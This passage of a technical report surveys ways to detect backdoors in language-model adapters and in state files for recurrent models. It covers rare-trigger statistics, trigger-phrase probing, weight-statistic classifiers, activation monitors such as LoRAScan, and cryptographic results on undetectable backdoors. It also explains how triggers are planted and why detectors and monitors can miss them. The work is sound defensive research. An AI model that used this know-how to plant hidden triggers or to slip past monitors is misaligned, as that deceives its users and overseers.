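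A paired test treats the base model as normal, so it can't find a problem that the base model already has. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) studied backdoors that attackers had put into a pretrained model before honest users tuned prompts for it. The backdoors survived because prompt tuning leaves the weights frozen, whereas ordinary fine-tuning weakened them as the amount of training data grew. Their detector correctly classified 92.8% of 960 models, half of which had backdoors. State tuning also freezes the weights, so anyone who tests a state file should get the base model from its original developer, not from whoever published the state.

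### Rare triggers

Random tests are more likely to find weaker refusals, which affect many prompts, than a backdoor, which may affect almost none. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 100,000, then 1,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding it, because the probability that they all miss it is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99.

| Random tests | Behaviour on 1 prompt in 1,000 | On 1 in 100,000 | On 1 in 10 million |
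|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | Almost certain | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | Almost certain | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain | 10% |

If the behaviour doesn't appear in 1,000 tests, the user can be 95% confident that it appears on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 prompts of the kind tested. But an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary users never type. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company could build in a backdoor that gets any loan approved after a slight change to the applicant's details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The bank's random accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor.

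Testers can do much better if a backdoor also responds to phrases other than the attacker's exact one. Lelle's adapters classified prompts as harmless or as attempted attacks, and the poisoned ones labelled an attack harmless if it began with a citation of a particular internet standard. Lelle put 21 phrases in front of the attacks and recorded how often each phrase made the adapter call them harmless. Lelle then calculated the average rate across all phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. For one strongly poisoned adapter, the most effective phrase worked every time and the average was 30%, a gap of 70 points. Both statistics were close to zero for a clean adapter.

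Each statistic perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones, even without the real trigger on the list, because the backdoor also responded to citations of other standards in the same series. When Lelle removed all of those citations too, the gap caught 83% of the poisoned adapters and the average caught 87%, with no false alarms. Every adapter they missed had been trained with only 15 to 19 poisoned examples, so its backdoor was unreliable. Four clean adapters are too few to establish the false alarm rate.

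It is hard to predict which other phrases will set off a backdoor. The same attack on Llama 3.2 1B produced a backdoor that responded to almost any phrase beginning with "per". When Lelle used a longer trigger made of common words, the backdoor responded to none of the other kinds of phrase on the list and could no longer be detected from the gap.

This method should be easier to adapt to state files than one that examines an adapter's weights, because it uses only the model's answers. Thresholds Lelle set on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also worked on a larger Qwen and a small Llama. But Lelle knew which wrong answer to look for. With a role-play state, a tester would have to look for phrases that make the loaded state's answers unusually different from the zero state's.

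### Statistics of the file itself

A detector that needs only the file could screen thousands of files without running a model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built one for LoRA adapters that changed the four attention matrices in one layer. For each matrix, they broke the change into independent patterns and computed five statistics:

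- the strength of the strongest pattern
- the overall size of the change
- the strongest pattern's share of the total strength
- how evenly the strength is spread across the patterns
- how far a few extreme entries stand out from the rest

This gives 20 numbers per adapter. The third statistic measures the strongest pattern's share of the total strength. If a change has three patterns with strengths 8, 1 and 1, that share is 80%, and with strengths 4, 3 and 3 it is 40%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected the share to be higher in poisoned adapters, because a backdoor is often a simple rule that one strong pattern can hold.

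They trained a separate classifier for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and tested each classifier on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters. None of the classifiers made a mistake.

However, the poisoned test adapters had the same two triggers as the training adapters, so the result doesn't show that the detector can find new kinds of attack. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector. It raised no false alarms on 150 clean adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%, or 200 false alarms in a repository of 10,000 clean files.

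Lelle's results contradict the main idea behind the detector. Measures of how concentrated the patterns were had AUCs of 0.52–0.64, little better than guessing. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a different statistic perfectly separated clean adapters from poisoned ones. It measured how much the size of the change varied across the 196 matrices that each adapter modified. The margin was thin, with a highest clean value of 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and a lowest poisoned value of 1.062 × 10⁻⁴. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the statistic's AUC fell to 0.65 because the random seed affected it more than the poisoning did.

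The two studies trained different parts of the model, which may explain the disagreement. Lelle's adapters also changed the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Replacing some of these layers' outputs with those from a clean adapter almost disabled the backdoor, but replacing the attention values did not. The other study's adapters changed only attention, so their backdoors had to be there. A backdoor's traces may therefore depend on which weights training can change, and state tuning changes none of the weights that the adapters changed in either study.

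Developers of a detector for state files would first have to choose new statistics. Qwen3.5-4B's state has 24 × 32 = 768 matrices, so computing the same five statistics for each would give 3,840 numbers per file. That is far too many for a classifier trained on 500 files to use reliably, unless the developers narrowed them down first.

They would also need a labelled collection of clean and poisoned state files, which does not appear to exist. Training 600 state files, the same as the number of adapters in each family, would take little more than a day. The few dozen published states can't be used instead, because they are for several different base models and nobody has established that they are clean.

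The clean states would have to come from many tasks and training recipes. RWKV's recipe uses a higher learning rate and far more steps than Young's, so it probably produces larger values. A detector trained only on clean states with small values might flag an RWKV state just because its values are large. The poisoned states could be harder to make, because no one appears to have published a working backdoor in a state. If researchers tried to make some and failed, that would be useful evidence about the risk.

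### Monitoring the model in use

Monitoring can catch a trigger that earlier tests missed, because it checks the prompts people actually send. Obidov and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor the activations inside an adapter. They run 40 clean prompts and select the 5% of the adapter's attachment points where the readings vary least. At each of these points, they compute a score for every new prompt:

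s = M · ln(1 + M/a)

where M is the largest activation at any token of the prompt and a is the average. A prompt with a largest activation of 10 and an average of 8 scores 8.1. If the average is only 1, the score is 24, because the activation is concentrated in a few tokens. The program rejects a prompt if its combined score is far above those of the clean prompts.

On 75 backdoored adapters, LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of prompts that contained a trigger. It also rejected 3.4% of clean prompts, which would be about 340 a day for a service that receives 10,000 clean prompts daily. If triggers are rare, almost all rejections would be false alarms.

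Obidov and colleagues leave state-space models to future work. LoRAScan can't monitor a state file directly, because it reads activations from an adapter's separate matrices, while an initial state mixes with the text's contribution from the first token. But a program could keep the two apart. For given keys, values and gates, the state in a Gated DeltaNet layer is the sum of the state it would have reached from zeros and whatever remains of the initial state. Calling that remainder D, the program could track it with

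Dₜ = αₜ Dₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ), starting from D₀ = S₀

This is the usual update without the term that writes new values. Multiplying D by the current query gives the initial state's direct contribution to the layer's output at that token. If a backdoor were stored under a key that queries from ordinary text never match, this contribution would stay near zero and then jump when the trigger appeared. The program would need memory for a second state and extra computation at every token. The program would also miss any influence that had already passed to later layers or the KV cache. No one appears to have tested this.

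CLASP monitors for a different attack, in which phrases in a document damage a recurrent model's memory. It runs the text through its own copy of Mamba and uses the resulting vectors to classify each token as malicious or harmless. Le Mercier and colleagues tested it on 2,483 résumés, with and without attack phrases. It scored 99.3% on F1, which combines the share of malicious documents caught with the share of alarms that were correct. When the attack phrases were unlike those in its training data, it scored 82% on the hardest group.

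CLASP could not detect a harmful state file, because its own Mamba processes only the text, not the state loaded into the other model. A developer could build a similar classifier into the model that loads the file, but normal behaviour would be hard to define. CLASP learned to find a few malicious tokens among ordinary ones, whereas a loaded state changes the model's vectors from the first token. A monitor calibrated with the state loaded would classify these changes as normal. A monitor calibrated from zeros might flag every state file, since even a harmless emoji state changes the vectors. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, it would need the same labelled collection as a detector that reads the file.

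### What theory rules out

Some backdoors are undetectable in principle, assuming standard cryptography is secure. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two ways to build them. The first adds a signature checker to a classifier. The checker tests whether part of each input is a valid signature and, if it is, changes the classifier's output. Without the secret key, no efficient method can find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. Someone who inspected the altered network might still notice the checker.

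The second method hides a backdoor even from someone who can see all the weights and training data. It applies to certain networks with one hidden layer and some randomly drawn weights. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but draws these weights from a rigged source. Distinguishing them from weights drawn from the standard source would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

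Neither result applies directly when the user already has trusted weights and receives only a state. An attacker can't add a signature checker to frozen weights, so the state would have to make the model's existing layers perform the check. This might be possible, since a computer with fixed circuits can run any program loaded into its memory. But a signature check needs long, exact arithmetic, and no one appears to have shown that a trained state can make a language model do this. The second method has no obvious equivalent, because state tuning normally starts from zeros, not random numbers. Still, a publisher who releases only the finished file could have produced its numbers in any way.

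Goldwasser and colleagues also consider whether a user could disable a backdoor without finding it, by training the network a little more. They prove that this can fail, because an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that further training does not change it. The maker of a state file can't add a layer to the user's model, so a few more steps of state tuning on trusted examples might work better against a backdoor in the file. This is untested, and an attacker could prepare for it.

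Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a result that favours defenders against backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples, meaning the answers paired with the inputs. Training that installs such a backdoor must teach the model to recognise triggers it hasn't seen before, so the same training is a way to learn the trigger rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run it too and get a model that recognises the triggers. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way.

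Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When the rule involved the whole list and was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

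The proof does not depend on which of a model's numbers training changes, so it should also apply to a state trained on poisoned labels. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and someone who has just downloaded a state file has none. The result would be more useful after an incident, when logs might contain such examples. The proof also doesn't cover training inputs that an attacker has optimised for a secret trigger, or a file whose numbers the attacker chose directly. Users can rule out directly chosen numbers by retraining the state from published data, because anything hidden in the new state would have to come from the training examples, which they can inspect.
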